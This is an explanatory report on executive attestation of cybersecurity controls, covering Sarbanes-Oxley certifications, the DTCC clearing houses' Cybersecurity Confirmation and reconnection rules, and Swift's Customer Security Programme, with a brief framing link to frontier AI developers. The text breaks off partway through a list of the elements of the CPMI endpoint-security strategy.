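# Executive attestation of cybersecurity and safety programmes in financial market infrastructure and frontier AI

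## What is an executive attestation, and what is it meant to do?

An executive attestation is a statement, signed by a named senior officer, that specified facts about a firm's controls are true. Brokerages in the United States make one about cybersecurity at least every two years, because the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which processes trades in US shares, requires it of every member. The latest round began in May 2026. According to DTCC's *NSCC Information for the Confirmation of a Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a notice from NSCC's parent company, each firm's Control Officer, a designated executive, would receive an electronic form on 20 May, and the firm would have 180 days to complete it. By completing the form, the officer affirms that the firm has put its written cybersecurity programme into practice. DTC, a sister company of NSCC, has a paper version, the *Confirmation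 of a Client Cybersecurity Program*, which the officer signs under the words "I am the designated senior executive authorized to attest to the above".

The officer vouches for an internal control programme, which consists of the written policies, technical safeguards, tests and responsibilities a firm uses to manage a given risk. NSCC and DTC are financial market infrastructure, the shared systems that clear, settle and record payments and securities trades. NSCC is a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees or processes the completion of their trades, so trouble at one member can reach the others. DTC said in a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that a failure or disruption at DTC could raise the risk of serious cash shortages spreading between financial institutions.

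Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify them by the computing power used in training and often by revenue. They also run control programmes, aimed at catastrophic risks from their models, and outsiders have much the same trouble telling whether the programmes work. Attestation by a senior officer is one possible remedy, and the financial sector has had a long time to try it.

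### Audits, examinations and warranties

The person who signs an attestation works for the firm that it describes. An auditor does not. The U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, defined an audit as an examination of a company's financial statements by an independent public accounting firm for the purpose of expressing an opinion on them. The auditor chooses tests, runs them and reports a conclusion; the executive makes a claim about the executive's own house. The vocabulary is unhelpful here, since the same Act also has auditors "attest to" what management says, and accountants use "attestation" for that outside work. It is clearer to call the auditor's product an opinion and keep "attestation" for the insider's signed claim. (Many rules call the insider's claim a "certification".)

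In a regulator's examination, government staff decide what to look at, ask for documents and reach their own findings, whether or not the firm has claimed anything beforehand. With an attestation, the firm makes a claim first, and the regulator may or may not check it.

A contractual warranty is the closest equivalent to an attestation. A supplier that warrants that its systems meet some standard is also stating a fact about its controls. But the company makes that promise, no individual has to vouch for it, and the usual remedy is money for the customer, often whether or not anyone at the supplier knew the statement was wrong. An attestation is made by a particular person, and what that person knew can matter a great deal. A clearing house's rules bind its members much as a contract would, so a brokerage's signed form has features of both an attestation and a warranty.

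These instruments can also build on one another. On the DTC form, the officer attests that a regulator, an outside specialist or the firm's internal auditors have reviewed the programme.

### The parts of an attestation

Two statements can look alike on the page and commit their signers to very different things. Eight parts make the difference:

- *Signer*. A chief executive controls the budget, while a head of security knows the systems. Few people do both.
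- *Recipient*. This may be a regulator, a business partner or the public, and it settles who can act on a falsehood.
- *Subject*. The statement may cover the whole firm, or only the machines that connect to the recipient.
- *Standard*. A published framework gives outsiders something to measure against. A firm that attests to its own policy can always rewrite the policy.
- *Period covered*. A statement "as of 31 December" is compatible with eleven bad months.
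- *Knowledge qualifier*. Wording such as "to the best of my knowledge" limits what the signer vouches for.
- *Supporting evidence*. The signer may have to hold test results, an independent assessment, or nothing at all.
- *Consequence of falsehood*. Possibilities include a fine, the loss of access to a network, a lawsuit and prison.

The knowledge qualifier can weaken an attestation. "Our systems are secure" is false if the systems are not secure, but "To my knowledge our systems are secure" is false only if the signer knew otherwise. An officer who never asked can therefore sign it honestly. A rule that permits the qualifier needs a separate duty to inquire, or it rewards officers for avoiding bad news. If a rule forbids the qualifier, careful officers may refuse to sign, because nobody in a large organisation can be sure of everything.

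### One changed word

The choice of verb affects what an attestation means as much as its qualifiers do. For example, a firm may have a policy that engineers must use a physical security key as well as a password to log in to its trading systems.

An officer who attests that the firm has *designed* this control is claiming that the policy would stop a thief with a stolen password if everyone followed it. A reader can test that claim from the document alone. Attesting that the firm has *implemented* the control means claiming that people have the keys and the login page requires them. To test that, someone has to inspect the system, but checking it on a single day is enough. Attesting that the control is *effective* means claiming that it works in practice, with no contractor exempt and no forgotten server still accepting a password alone. Testing that requires a sample of logins over months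 or a hired team that tries to break in.

A firm with one forgotten server could truthfully sign the first statement and probably the second, but the third would be false. The evidence also becomes more expensive to produce at each step, so firms have reason to prefer the earlier verbs, and recipients have reason to check which verb was used. The NSCC notice uses the middle one, since its confirmation "affirms the implementation" of the programme.

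### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

The modern pattern for executive attestation in the United States comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It applies to companies that file periodic reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three of its sections matter here, and they differ in who makes a statement and what it covers.

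Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief each certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untruth or misleading omission and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and state that they have designed them, evaluated their effectiveness and presented their conclusions. Finally, they certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies, any material weakness (a control failing serious enough that an important error might not be prevented or detected) and any fraud, large or small, that involves people with a significant role in the controls.

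The knowledge qualifier covers the statements about the report but not the statements about controls. This makes sense because an officer may not know whether a distant subsidiary has misstated its sales, but does know whether he or she carried out an evaluation. The officers certify that they have presented their conclusions about effectiveness, so the certification is true even if they conclude that the controls do not work, provided the report says so.

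The SEC had proposed its own certification rule in June 2002 and now had thirty days to implement the section by adopting the version Congress had written. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) made three choices that later schemes have also had to make. First, it fixed the text and forbade signers to alter the wording "in any respect", even where the change looked trivial. Second, it read "fairly presents" as a broader test than compliance with accounting rules, so officers could sign a false certification even if their company had followed every accounting rule. Third, it distinguished *internal controls*, which concern financial reporting, from *disclosure controls and procedures*, a term the SEC coined for the means by which a company gathers everything it must disclose, including non-financial facts, and gets it into its reports on time. The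 officers' statements about design and evaluation apply to the second, wider kind. The SEC revised the certifications in 2003, as FindLaw reported, so the 2002 text differs from the one officers sign today.

Section 404 covers only internal control over financial reporting. It requires each annual report to include management's assessment of whether that control was effective at the end of the financial year. The SEC implemented this requirement with *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). At larger companies, the outside auditor must also report on management's assessment, which section 302 does not require.

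Section 906 is the criminal provision, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires the same two officers to attach a written statement that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's condition. The statement is not qualified by the officers' knowledge, but an officer commits a crime only by certifying a report while knowing that it falls short. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the officer certifies "willfully". Both tiers require knowledge, and the section does not specify what wilfulness adds.

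| Part | Section 302 | Section 404 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Chief executive and finance chief | Management; also the auditor at larger companies | Chief executive and finance chief |
| Recipient | SEC and investors | SEC and investors | SEC and investors |
| Subject | The report, and the controls behind it | Internal control over financial reporting | The report |
| Standard | No material untruth; fair presentation | Effectiveness | Full compliance; fair presentation |
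| Period covered | Each quarterly or annual report; in the 2002 text, an evaluation within the 90 days before filing | Last day of the financial year | Each periodic report with financial statements |
| Knowledge qualifier | On statements about the report only | None | None in the statement, but the crime requires knowledge |
| Supporting evidence | The officers' own evaluation | Management's assessment; auditor's work at larger companies | None named |
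| Consequence of falsehood | SEC action; fraud suits by the SEC or investors | Same penalties as a breach of the Exchange Act | Fine, prison or both |

The auditor's part in section 404 may soon shrink. In May 2026 the SEC proposed simplifying its five partly overlapping classes of company, which its fact sheet, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework*, lists. Full duties would begin at a company size of $2 billion, up from $700 million. The SEC estimates that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies from the auditor's opinion on controls, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Together with those already exempt, roughly four in five companies would have no such opinion. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that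 Congress had meant lighter treatment for new and small companies, whereas the proposal would make it the norm for public companies. He questioned whether the SEC has the authority to do that. Final rules could come in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The statutory exemption covers only the auditor's opinion, so management would still assess its own controls and the two officers would still sign, but investors in most public companies would have no outside opinion on controls to compare with management's.

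### Sub-certification

The chief executive of a company with fifty subsidiaries cannot see all its controls at work first-hand. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore has officers certify that they have designed controls to ensure that important information about the company and its subsidiaries "is made known to such officers by others within those entities". Neither the Act nor the SEC prescribes a procedure for this. The SEC recommended only that companies set up a committee to decide what they must disclose.

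One common answer is sub-certification, in which the senior signer relies on signed statements from subordinates or suppliers. For example, plant managers and local accountants sign statements to the head of their division. The division head then signs a similar statement to the finance chief, saying that the division's figures are right and its controls have worked, or listing where they have not. At the top of the hierarchy, two people sign for the whole company.

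Sub-certification puts questions to the people who can answer them and records who said what. A finance chief with two hundred clean sub-certifications knows that two hundred people signed, which is good evidence about the controls only if those people checked them. The top signer also remains responsible to the outside world. Under section 302, the principal officers must certify regardless of what their staff have signed for them. NSCC likewise requires a brokerage that connects through a third party to have its own Control Officer complete the confirmation.

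### Four things a signature is supposed to do

The first purpose of an attestation is to make the signer inquire. In 2002 the SEC attributed part of the loss of investor confidence to a belief that executives paid too little attention to their companies' reports. It described the burden of the new certification as "reading and thinking critically" about each report, which it estimated would take five extra hours for a foreign company's annual report. Evaluating controls was to take more effort, and the SEC hoped it would expose weaknesses before a breakdown did.

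Signing an attestation also establishes who is responsible. When controls fail in a big organisation, many people have often contributed, and each can blame someone else. Under section 302, the officers state explicitly that they are responsible for establishing and maintaining the controls. On the DTC form, the firm confirms that it has given one senior executive the authority to run the cybersecurity programme and made that person accountable for it. Responsibility is assigned before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to avoid it.

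An attestation is also meant to inform its recipient. FICC (2019), a third DTCC clearing house, which handles government and mortgage bonds, proposed to define its members' confirmation as "a signed, written representation" about the firm's cybersecurity programme. When the SEC approved the rule, it reasoned that the confirmations should give FICC useful information, and that FICC could better reduce its cyber risk by requiring them for connection to its network. This works only if firms with bad programmes answer differently from firms with good ones, or do not seek to connect.

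Finally, a signature is meant to make it easier to punish executives afterwards. According to the SEC, the certification created a new legal obligation for the two officers but did not alter the standard of liability, and they could already answer for material misstatements under general anti-fraud law. The certification mostly helps with proof. A prosecutor or plaintiff who must show what an executive knew, or recklessly ignored, can start from a dated document in which the executive claims to have reviewed the report and evaluated the controls. An officer who signed without checking would then find it hard to claim ignorance. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a legal commentary, adds that serious deficiencies in disclosure controls would themselves support an allegation of recklessness, which is enough for a securities fraud claim.

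The third and fourth purposes conflict. A recipient who wants to learn about weaknesses needs signers to be candid, but a signer who expects the document to be used in court will ask a lawyer how little they can disclose. Fixed wording stops the signer from hedging, but it also leaves a candid officer no room to explain what is wrong. Section 302 addresses this by keeping the certification uniform and having officers disclose problems in the report, to the auditors and to the audit committee.

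## What does a US clearing house require its members' executives to sign?

NSCC, DTC and FICC, the three clearing subsidiaries of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), require a form called the Cybersecurity Confirmation. Its wording is fixed, like that of a section 302 certification, but it has no place for the signer to report a problem. According to DTCC's *FAQs*, a page for members, the form is meant to provide assurance that each firm manages its cyber risk under a framework the industry accepts. The scheme "does not set any new control standards", so the officer attests that the firm follows a standard set by someone else.

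### How one member's breach can reach the others

NSCC guarantees almost every trade between brokers in US shares, exchange-traded funds, and corporate and municipal bonds, according to the SEC (2019). Members send it instructions through a service provider, over the internet, or over SMART, a network DTCC manages that connects its sites to theirs.

An intruder who takes over a brokerage's back-office systems may be able to send NSCC instructions that look like the brokerage's own. Weak controls at a member "could allow for malicious or unauthorized usage of the link", according to NSCC's *Form 19b-4* (2019), which proposed the confirmation. NSCC can cut the link, but that also stops the brokerage's genuine trades from arriving, while the firms on the other side wait for their cash or shares. NSCC has guaranteed those trades, so it could bear part of the loss.

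A brokerage pays the whole cost of its own security but shares the benefit with every other member, which gives it a reason to spend too little. Before the confirmation, NSCC let firms connect without collecting any information about the security of their systems, so it could not tell whether they were spending too little.

### The 2019 filings

The risk committee of NSCC's board approved the idea in December 2017, and NSCC filed it with the SEC in October 2019. DTC and FICC filed near-identical proposals at the same time. The SEC published NSCC's proposal on 30 October, received no comment letters and approved it on 9 December.

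Members may have stayed silent because they expected little extra work, as NSCC had argued would be the case for most of them. Existing SEC rules on identity theft, customer records and market access already required many members to have safeguards, and NSCC believed that their senior managers already had ways of verifying these. It conceded that the rule would burden the remaining firms, which would have to build a programme, find someone to review it and fix whatever the reviewer found. NSCC gave no figure for how many firms would face this burden.

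The SEC had to decide whether the rule was consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, which requires a clearing house's rules to promote prompt and accurate settlement and protect the assets in its care. It found that the rule was consistent, for the same reason it gave for FICC: confirmations "should" provide useful information. Whether that prediction has come true depends on what the form contains.

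### What the officer signs

NSCC requires a confirmation from applicants and existing members, and may require one from non-member organisations that report trade data to it. The statements in the confirmation cover the two years before signing.

The officer first selects the frameworks that the firm uses and says whether it connects through a third party. After the statement that puts a senior executive in charge of the programme come seven representations, which the rule itself also lists:

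| The officer states that the firm... | This commits the signer to | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| has defined and maintains a comprehensive programme that considers threats and protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its systems and information | The existence and upkeep of a programme for the whole firm | Which safeguards the programme must include |
| has a written policy that senior management or the board has approved, and a framework in line with industry standards | A document, an approval and a choice of published standard | How close "in alignment" has to be |
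| if it connects through a supplier, has an appropriate programme to evaluate the supplier's risks and review its assurance reports | Someone at the firm reading the supplier's reports | What the firm does if a report is bad |
| has a programme that protects the part of its system that connects to NSCC | Actual protection of the link | How anyone would measure the protection |
| has an established process for fixing cyber issues to meet its legal requirements | A repair procedure | Whether it has fixed the problems it knows about |
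| updates its risk processes periodically, after a risk assessment or a change in technology, business, threats or regulation | Some revision over time | How often |
| has had a comprehensive review by one of four kinds of reviewer | A review having taken place | What the reviewer found |

Most of these representations are claims about design or implementation. The one about the link to NSCC comes closest to a claim of effectiveness, which makes sense because the link is the part of the firm's system that most directly concerns NSCC. It is also the hardest to sign with confidence, because the link may have stayed secure for two years only by luck.

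The 2019 form contains no knowledge qualifier, but words such as "appropriate", "comprehensive" and "periodically" give a signer nearly as much room. A firm that reviews its suppliers badly can still believe that its review programme is appropriate. The Control Officer also signs "on behalf of The Company" and, unlike a chief executive under section 302, does not have to certify having personally reviewed anything.

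DTCC lets each firm choose the officer who signs, and says it is usually the chief information security officer, a board member or a security manager.

For the clearing house, the larger problem is that every firm that completes the form makes the same seven statements. Answers can differ only in the frameworks, the use of a third party, the kind of review and the officer's details. A firm with a gap in its programme can close it in time, sign anyway or fail to deliver the form. It cannot use the form to report that six statements are true and that it expects the seventh to be true by March. NSCC hoped that confirmations would help it "target potential vulnerabilities", but it is hard to see how identical statements could do that. NSCC can learn which firms will not sign. Its rules also let it demand further reports from members, so an odd answer could at least prompt it to follow up.

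A firm's choice of framework gives the reader only a little information. The 2019 form named six frameworks, including the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. DTCC's page now gives twelve examples, among them a small-firm checklist from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, and NSCC said that it would consider others on request. A global bank with an ISO certificate and a small broker with a checklist sign the same sentence about alignment with best practice. This flexibility is probably unavoidable when members differ so much in size, but it means that a reader learns little from the sentence without also checking which framework the firm picked.

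### Who reviewed the programme?

The last of the seven representations is the only one that involves anyone checking. The rule accepts a review by any of the following:

- a regulator that assesses the programme against a recognised framework or standard;
- an independent outside firm with expertise in cybersecurity, for example through an ISO 27001 certification or a NIST assessment;
- an internal audit function that reports directly to the board or one of its committees, and shares its findings with them;
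- the firm itself, if it has filed and maintains a current certification of compliance with New York's cybersecurity regulation.

NSCC lets a firm act as its own reviewer if it has a current New York certification, a filing in which the firm tells the state's financial regulator that it complies with the state's cybersecurity rules. NSCC reasoned that New York already requires firms to confirm that they have a comprehensive programme, and considered this sufficient for its purposes.

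A firm can therefore satisfy the whole Cybersecurity Confirmation without anyone independent having examined its controls. The same head of security may sign both the confirmation and the New York certification on the basis of the same internal work, and if that work missed something, both statements are wrong. In that case, a clearing house that receives the confirmation gains no additional evidence about the firm from knowing of the certification.

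This arrangement lets NSCC benefit from New York's enforcement without doing any itself, since a false filing to a state regulator can have consequences that a false form to a clearing house may not. A firm that takes its New York filing seriously also has little to gain from a second review of the same programme. But the arrangement's value then depends on how often New York catches false certifications, which NSCC does not control.

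The other three routes are better but less demanding than they sound, because the firm represents only that a review took place. It can truthfully say this even if its auditors found a dozen serious failings, and the 2019 rule does not require it to attach the findings. On the internal audit route, the auditors must at least report the result to the board, which has power over the firm.

### The 2026 round

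In the 2026 round, members have until 16 November to sign, which is the minimum 180 days' notice that NSCC must give. NSCC originally justified the long notice by saying that firms would need time to compare their programmes with the representations and, if necessary, find a reviewer. A firm that starts in May and finds a gap has about six months to close it before anyone has to sign, and this preparation may improve security more than the signature does.

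The officer completes and signs the form electronically through DocuSign. DTCC told members in its May notice that it would reject printed or hand-signed forms. The officer receives a copy once DTCC approves the completed form, but DTCC does not explain what the approval involves. It warns members that they cannot edit or update a form after submitting it. This prevents a firm from improving an old answer after a breach, but it also makes errors harder to fix. The 2019 rule has no procedure for correcting a confirmation. It also does not require a new one if, for example, the firm cuts half its security team a month after signing, even though the next round may be two years away.

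A brokerage that connects through a service provider must still sign for itself, and it needs its own written programme even if it buys all its security software and services from outside suppliers. This is a good rule because only the brokerage knows which of its staff can use the connection, even if the provider runs it. A provider that signed for two hundred clients would in practice be vouching for offices it had never visited.

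### What happens to a firm that does not sign, or signs falsely

The 2019 filing describes sanctions only in general terms. NSCC said that because the confirmation is a condition of membership, it could refuse to connect an applicant and "take action against any Member" whose lack of a proper programme might put NSCC at greater risk. The filing does not include a fine, a penalty specifically for a false confirmation, or personal liability for the officer, such as the prison terms in section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

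A threat to refuse an applicant is more credible than a threat to cut off an established member over paperwork, because nobody else depends on the applicant yet. Disconnecting a large member would cause some of the disruption the confirmation is supposed to prevent, and both sides know it. A modest automatic fine for late confirmations would be easier to impose, but it would not address false ones.

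There appears to be no public case of NSCC, DTC or FICC refusing a connection or disciplining a member over a Cybersecurity Confirmation. DTCC also does not seem to publish how many members answer late or which kind of review they rely on. Without any figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the absence of cases means that members comply, that the clearing houses settle problems privately, or that nobody checks.

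### Disconnection, and the way back

The clearing houses use different rules once a problem has occurred. In 2021 NSCC proposed a new Rule 60A for when it has to disconnect a member or service provider because of "an imminent threat of harm", in the words of the SEC notice, to NSCC, its members or others. The SEC (2021) approved the rule that October.

The rule gave NSCC the power to disconnect a firm but did not set out how the firm could return. The clearing houses proposed to fill this gap on 14 March 2025, more than a year after DTC had obtained approval from its board's risk committee. This time members objected. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade group for US securities firms, sent a critical letter in April, and in June the clearing houses amended the proposal largely in response. According to the SEC (2025), they made these changes, among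 others:

- *Which incidents count*. Members would originally have had to report actual or "reasonably anticipated" trouble in any of their systems. The amendment covers only incidents in systems connected to DTCC's.
- *Reporting on other firms*. The amendment removed a duty to tell the clearing house when a member knew that an unaffiliated participant was in trouble.
- *Who may investigate*. The original excluded any cybersecurity firm affiliated with DTCC or with any participant. The amendment excludes only the disconnected participant itself, its affiliates and its connection providers. The firm must be "experienced" in financial-sector cybersecurity, where the original had required it to specialise.
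- *What the clearing house sees*. The participant may submit a summary of the cybersecurity firm's report in place of the report, because of worries about handing over confidential information that could move markets.

Most of this narrowing is reasonable, since a clearing house doesn't need a report every time a member's payroll software crashes. The last change has a more serious drawback, because a summary may give only the conclusions and leave out the detail that lets a reader of the full report judge how thorough the investigation was.

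The SEC approved the amended rules in November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages* (2025). PolicyRisk is a website of apparently automated summaries of federal notices, and its headlines can be misleading. Its *SEC Clears Path for Clearing Corp to Fix Tech Glitches Smoothly* (2025) summarised the March notice, which only published the proposal for comment. The November page is more credible because it includes the June amendments and is dated 20 November, two days before the decision deadline given in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Depository Trust Company; Fixed Income Clearing Corporation*.

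The final rules, as PolicyRisk describes them, require a participant that suffers a disruption to notify the clearing house in writing immediately, and within two hours at the latest. If the clearing house disconnects the participant, it must supply the cybersecurity firm's report or a summary, an attestation by one of its officers, and an indemnity (a promise to cover specified losses) in terms the clearing house accepts before it can return. The report must give a timeline and the root cause, and confirm that the participant has resolved all severe and critical problems and that its systems have run normally for at least 72 hours. The participant must then show in a test environment that it can send and receive messages, resubmit old ones, reverse transactions, confirm that messages have arrived intact, and communicate by some other means if the main one fails. Finally, at least two members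 of the clearing houses' most senior management committee must approve the reconnection.

The sanctions are also more explicit. A participant that breaks the disruption rules is subject to any disciplinary measure the clearing house's rulebook allows, and may have to take responsibility for its connection provider's failures.

### The routine statement and the one after an incident

| | Cybersecurity Confirmation | Reconnection |
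|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Application, then at least every two years | Disconnection after a disruption |
| Signer | Control Officer | An officer of the participant |
| Question | Does the firm have a programme, and has someone reviewed it? | What went wrong, and has the firm fixed it? |
| Outside evidence | Optional, and the findings stay with the firm | Compulsory, and the clearing house receives the report or a summary |
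| Check by the clearing house | DTCC approves the completed form | Technical tests and approval by at least two senior managers |
| Promise to pay for losses | None | Indemnity |

The officer's signature matters much less in reconnection than in the routine confirmation, where it is most of what the clearing house receives. After an incident, the clearing house also receives an investigation, a set of tests and a promise of money, and it could probably make its decision without the signature. The signature does commit someone inside the firm to the firm's account of events, which an outside investigator cannot do.

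There are good reasons to demand more of a member after an incident. The incident replaces the vague question of whether the firm is secure with a narrower one that an investigator can answer. It also gives the clearing house more leverage, because a disconnected brokerage is losing business and will accept almost any terms, while a connected one can object through its trade group. Requiring an outside report only from the few firms that have had a serious failure is also far cheaper than requiring one from every member every two years.

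However, the good evidence arrives only after the damage. Even a serious breach would not prove that the firm's last confirmation was false, because the firm may well have had the written policy, recognised framework, repair process and reviewer it described. The breach would cast real doubt only on the representation that the programme protects the link to the clearing house, and the 2025 rules concentrate on those connected systems. A clearing house could test whether its routine confirmations are informative by comparing each disruption report with what the same firm had signed beforehand. Swift, the messaging network that banks use for payments, backs the routine statement with an independent assessment, so it gets better evidence without waiting for an incident.

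## Why did payment networks add independent assessment to self-attestation?

Swift's users at first attested to their own security without independent assessment. Since 2021, they have also needed an assessment by someone who does not run the controls. Swift explained the change only briefly, but its programme gives users a reason to overstate their security, so an independent check is useful.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

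In 2016 attackers stole about $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They used the bank's compromised Swift credentials to send fraudulent payment instructions, according to Elevate Consult, a firm that advises on Swift compliance. A bank that receives an instruction with the right credentials has little reason to doubt it. Swift could therefore deliver fraudulent instructions even if its own network was secure.

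Swift launched its Customer Security Programme the same year. The guide *Swift Customer Security Programme v2025* from BDO, an accounting firm that carries out Swift assessments, attributes the programme to breaches at financial institutions.

### How Swift's programme works

Swift publishes a list of security measures, the Customer Security Controls Framework, and revises it every year. Users must implement the *mandatory* controls that apply to them, while Swift only recommends the *advisory* ones. The controls cover matters such as separating critical systems from the general office network, protecting credentials and detecting unusual transactions. The yearly cycle, which Swift's *Customer Security Programme* sets out for users, has five steps:

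1. *Find out which controls apply.* This depends on the user's architecture type, which reflects how much of the Swift connection it runs itself. A user with the full set of components in-house is type A1. One that outsources its connection is usually A4 or B, and some controls may not apply to it.
2. *Put the controls in place.* Swift releases each version in July, a year before users begin attesting to it.
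3. *Have someone independent assess them.*
4. *Attest between July and 31 December.* The user states its level of compliance with each applicable control. If it does not meet one, it gives a date by which it will, and updates the attestation afterwards. New users must attest before they go live.
5. *Share the result.* Counterparties, the institutions with which a user exchanges payments, can see the details if the user grants them access. Supervisors can see the results too.

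Unlike the Cybersecurity Confirmation, this attestation lets a firm admit a gap without refusing to sign.

It is less clear who vouches for the attestation. Under Swift's guide, the institution submits it, but the guide does not specify the rank of the person who submits or approves it. The Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro countries, describes the submitter as the "first line function", the part of a firm that runs the controls. If that function alone handles the attestation, the firm's leaders have less reason to ask questions.

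Swift is not a regulator, and its main sanction is to tell one. According to Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, it reserves the right to report users that:

- have no valid attestation;
- do not comply with the mandatory controls;
- have not had an independent assessment;
- connect through a non-compliant service provider;
- have not completed an external assessment that Swift ordered.

A user that fails to attest breaches its contract with Swift. BDO tells its clients that users are not removed from the network for admitting noncompliance. However, counterparties can see a user's status, and Swift informs the user's supervisor. It makes sense to treat users that admit noncompliance more leniently than those that don't attest, because a user that feared removal would be tempted to lie.

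### From self-attestation to assessment

Swift introduced the controls in April 2017. Users had only to state how far they complied by the end of that year, then confirm full compliance by the end of 2018. They could do both without independent assessment, and even central banks did so. The Eurosystem's *SWIFT CSP 2019* (2019), a public statement about the Swift connection of TARGET2, then its system for large euro payments, lists the type of evaluation as "Self-assessment".

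Swift then announced that every attestation for 2020 would need an independent assessment, "to enhance the overall integrity of attestations". The requirement took effect in 2021, a year later than planned, according to Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022). Neither announcement includes an estimate of how many self-attestations had been wrong, so an outsider cannot tell whether Swift was responding to false statements it had found or guarding against ones it expected.

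Swift most likely added independent assessment because it had made attestations commercially valuable. From the start it urged banks to consider their counterparties' attestations when deciding how to do business with them, and its report on the 2017 round credited this sharing of attestations with driving compliance. But if a clean attestation helps a bank keep its counterparties, a bank that falls short has a reason to claim compliance falsely, and its counterparties cannot inspect its systems to check. NSCC's members have less reason to overstate their compliance because they do not show their confirmations to one another.

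The check is fairly light. Swift's *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences* describes it as an assessment, not a full audit, which makes it cheaper and quicker. An outside firm may do it, or the user's own risk, compliance or internal audit staff, provided they are independent of the people who run the controls. An outside firm must have experience of cybersecurity assessments, and its assessors must hold relevant professional certificates.

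BDO explains that an audit follows professional standards and verifies that controls operated effectively over a past period, whereas an assessment, which costs users less, is a higher-level review without strict rules on testing and reporting. An assessor might therefore confirm that a bank has implemented a control without confirming that it is effective. The assessor may also reuse the previous year's conclusion about a control if nothing material has changed and that conclusion did not rely on older work, so an assessor may examine a given control afresh only every second year.

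An internal assessor also shares the firm's interest in a clean result. Swift limits this problem by requiring some users to have an external assessment. It picks them at random each year, with a higher chance of picking users it considers high-risk, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. This keeps many users careful without externally assessing all of them, since any of them might be picked. Swift does not seem to publish how often the external assessors disagree with users' attestations, which would probably be the best available measure of whether the attestations are true.

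The figure in Deloitte's title comes from a year in which Deloitte carried out more than 200 assessments. After the institutions fixed the problems Deloitte found, the share that failed dropped to 10%. If these results are typical, most large institutions have a gap when the assessor arrives, and the assessment gets most of them to close it.

The banks were clients of Deloitte, which sells these assessments, so they are not a random sample of Swift's users and may not be typical. Deloitte also describes the result inconsistently. Elsewhere on the page it says that the 80% "weren't compliant with any assessed controls", which is hard to believe of large banks. It presumably means that they missed at least one control, which could be a minor matter. There is also no comparison group, and some of these banks might have found the same gaps themselves. The figure is still some reason to think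 that assessors find gaps, but it does not measure how many more they find than a careful self-assessment would.

### What the attestation rates measure

Swift has published exact attestation rates for at least three years:

| Year | Users that attested | Their share of Swift traffic | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Over 99% | Not required |
| 2019 | 91% | Over 99% | Not required |
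| 2021 | 89% | Over 99% | From over 94% of those that attested |

In its 2022 review, Swift described attestation rates over five years as consistently around 90%. The new requirement for independent assessment does not seem to have discouraged many users from attesting, although it took time and money. In 2021, 89% of users attested, and 94% of those attestations were independently assessed. Roughly one user in six therefore had no independently assessed attestation.

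These rates measure the share of users that submitted an attestation. A bank counts towards them even if it admits to missing ten controls or falsely claims to meet them all. Swift's review also refers to high compliance rates, but neither it nor the announcements for 2017 and 2019 give the share of users that met every mandatory control. The attestation rates also don't show whether thefts have become rarer.

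The risk of theft depends more on the number of badly protected users than on how many messages they send, because a thief needs only one working connection. The network has more than 11,000 institutions, so 11% is about 1,200. They send under 1% of the messages, but a small user with few security staff may be an easier target than a global bank.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A steady attestation rate hides some progress, because the standard has risen from 19 mandatory controls in 2019 to 21 in 2020, 25 in 2025 and 26 in 2026. Swift often raises the standard by making an advisory control mandatory, so the advisory list gives users some warning of future requirements.

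In its guide to the 2025 framework, BDO emphasises a control on outsourcing that Swift had made mandatory for every architecture type. BDO says this change was made in 2024, so the 2025 version probably carried it over. Users must keep track of the suppliers that perform critical activities for them, periodically assess the suppliers' risks and obtain assurance about their controls. BDO had found that many organisations had a policy on suppliers but often had not established procedures for assessing them, or had not implemented those procedures properly.

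The 2026 framework has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls. Earlier versions concentrated on the "secure zone", the segment of a user's network that isolates Swift systems. According to Deloitte, the new version extends mandatory protection to data moving between that zone and back-office systems involved in payments. It also covers the "customer client connector", a component that connects out to the Swift network. The total is still 32 controls, which fits with Swift having made its existing advisory control on back-office data mandatory. BDO had warned that links to older back-office systems would probably need the biggest investment.

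Extending the requirements to the back office is sensible, since a thief who can alter a payment there may not need to enter the secure zone. It also means that a bank that attested truthfully in 2025 could repeat the statement in 2026 and be wrong, without having changed anything.

### The 2018 endpoint-security strategy

Other payment systems are exposed to the same kind of theft. In May 2018 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, published *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security*, a strategy against fraud in wholesale payments, the large transfers that financial institutions make to one another. The strategy started from recent cases in which criminals had exploited weak security at one endpoint. An endpoint is a point at which two parties exchange payment instructions,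 including physical devices such as computers, according to Central Banking's *CPMI plans response to growth of wholesale payments fraud*.

The strategy has seven elements, which Mondaq lists:

- identifying and understanding the risks;
- establishing endpoint security requirements;
- promoting adherence to them;
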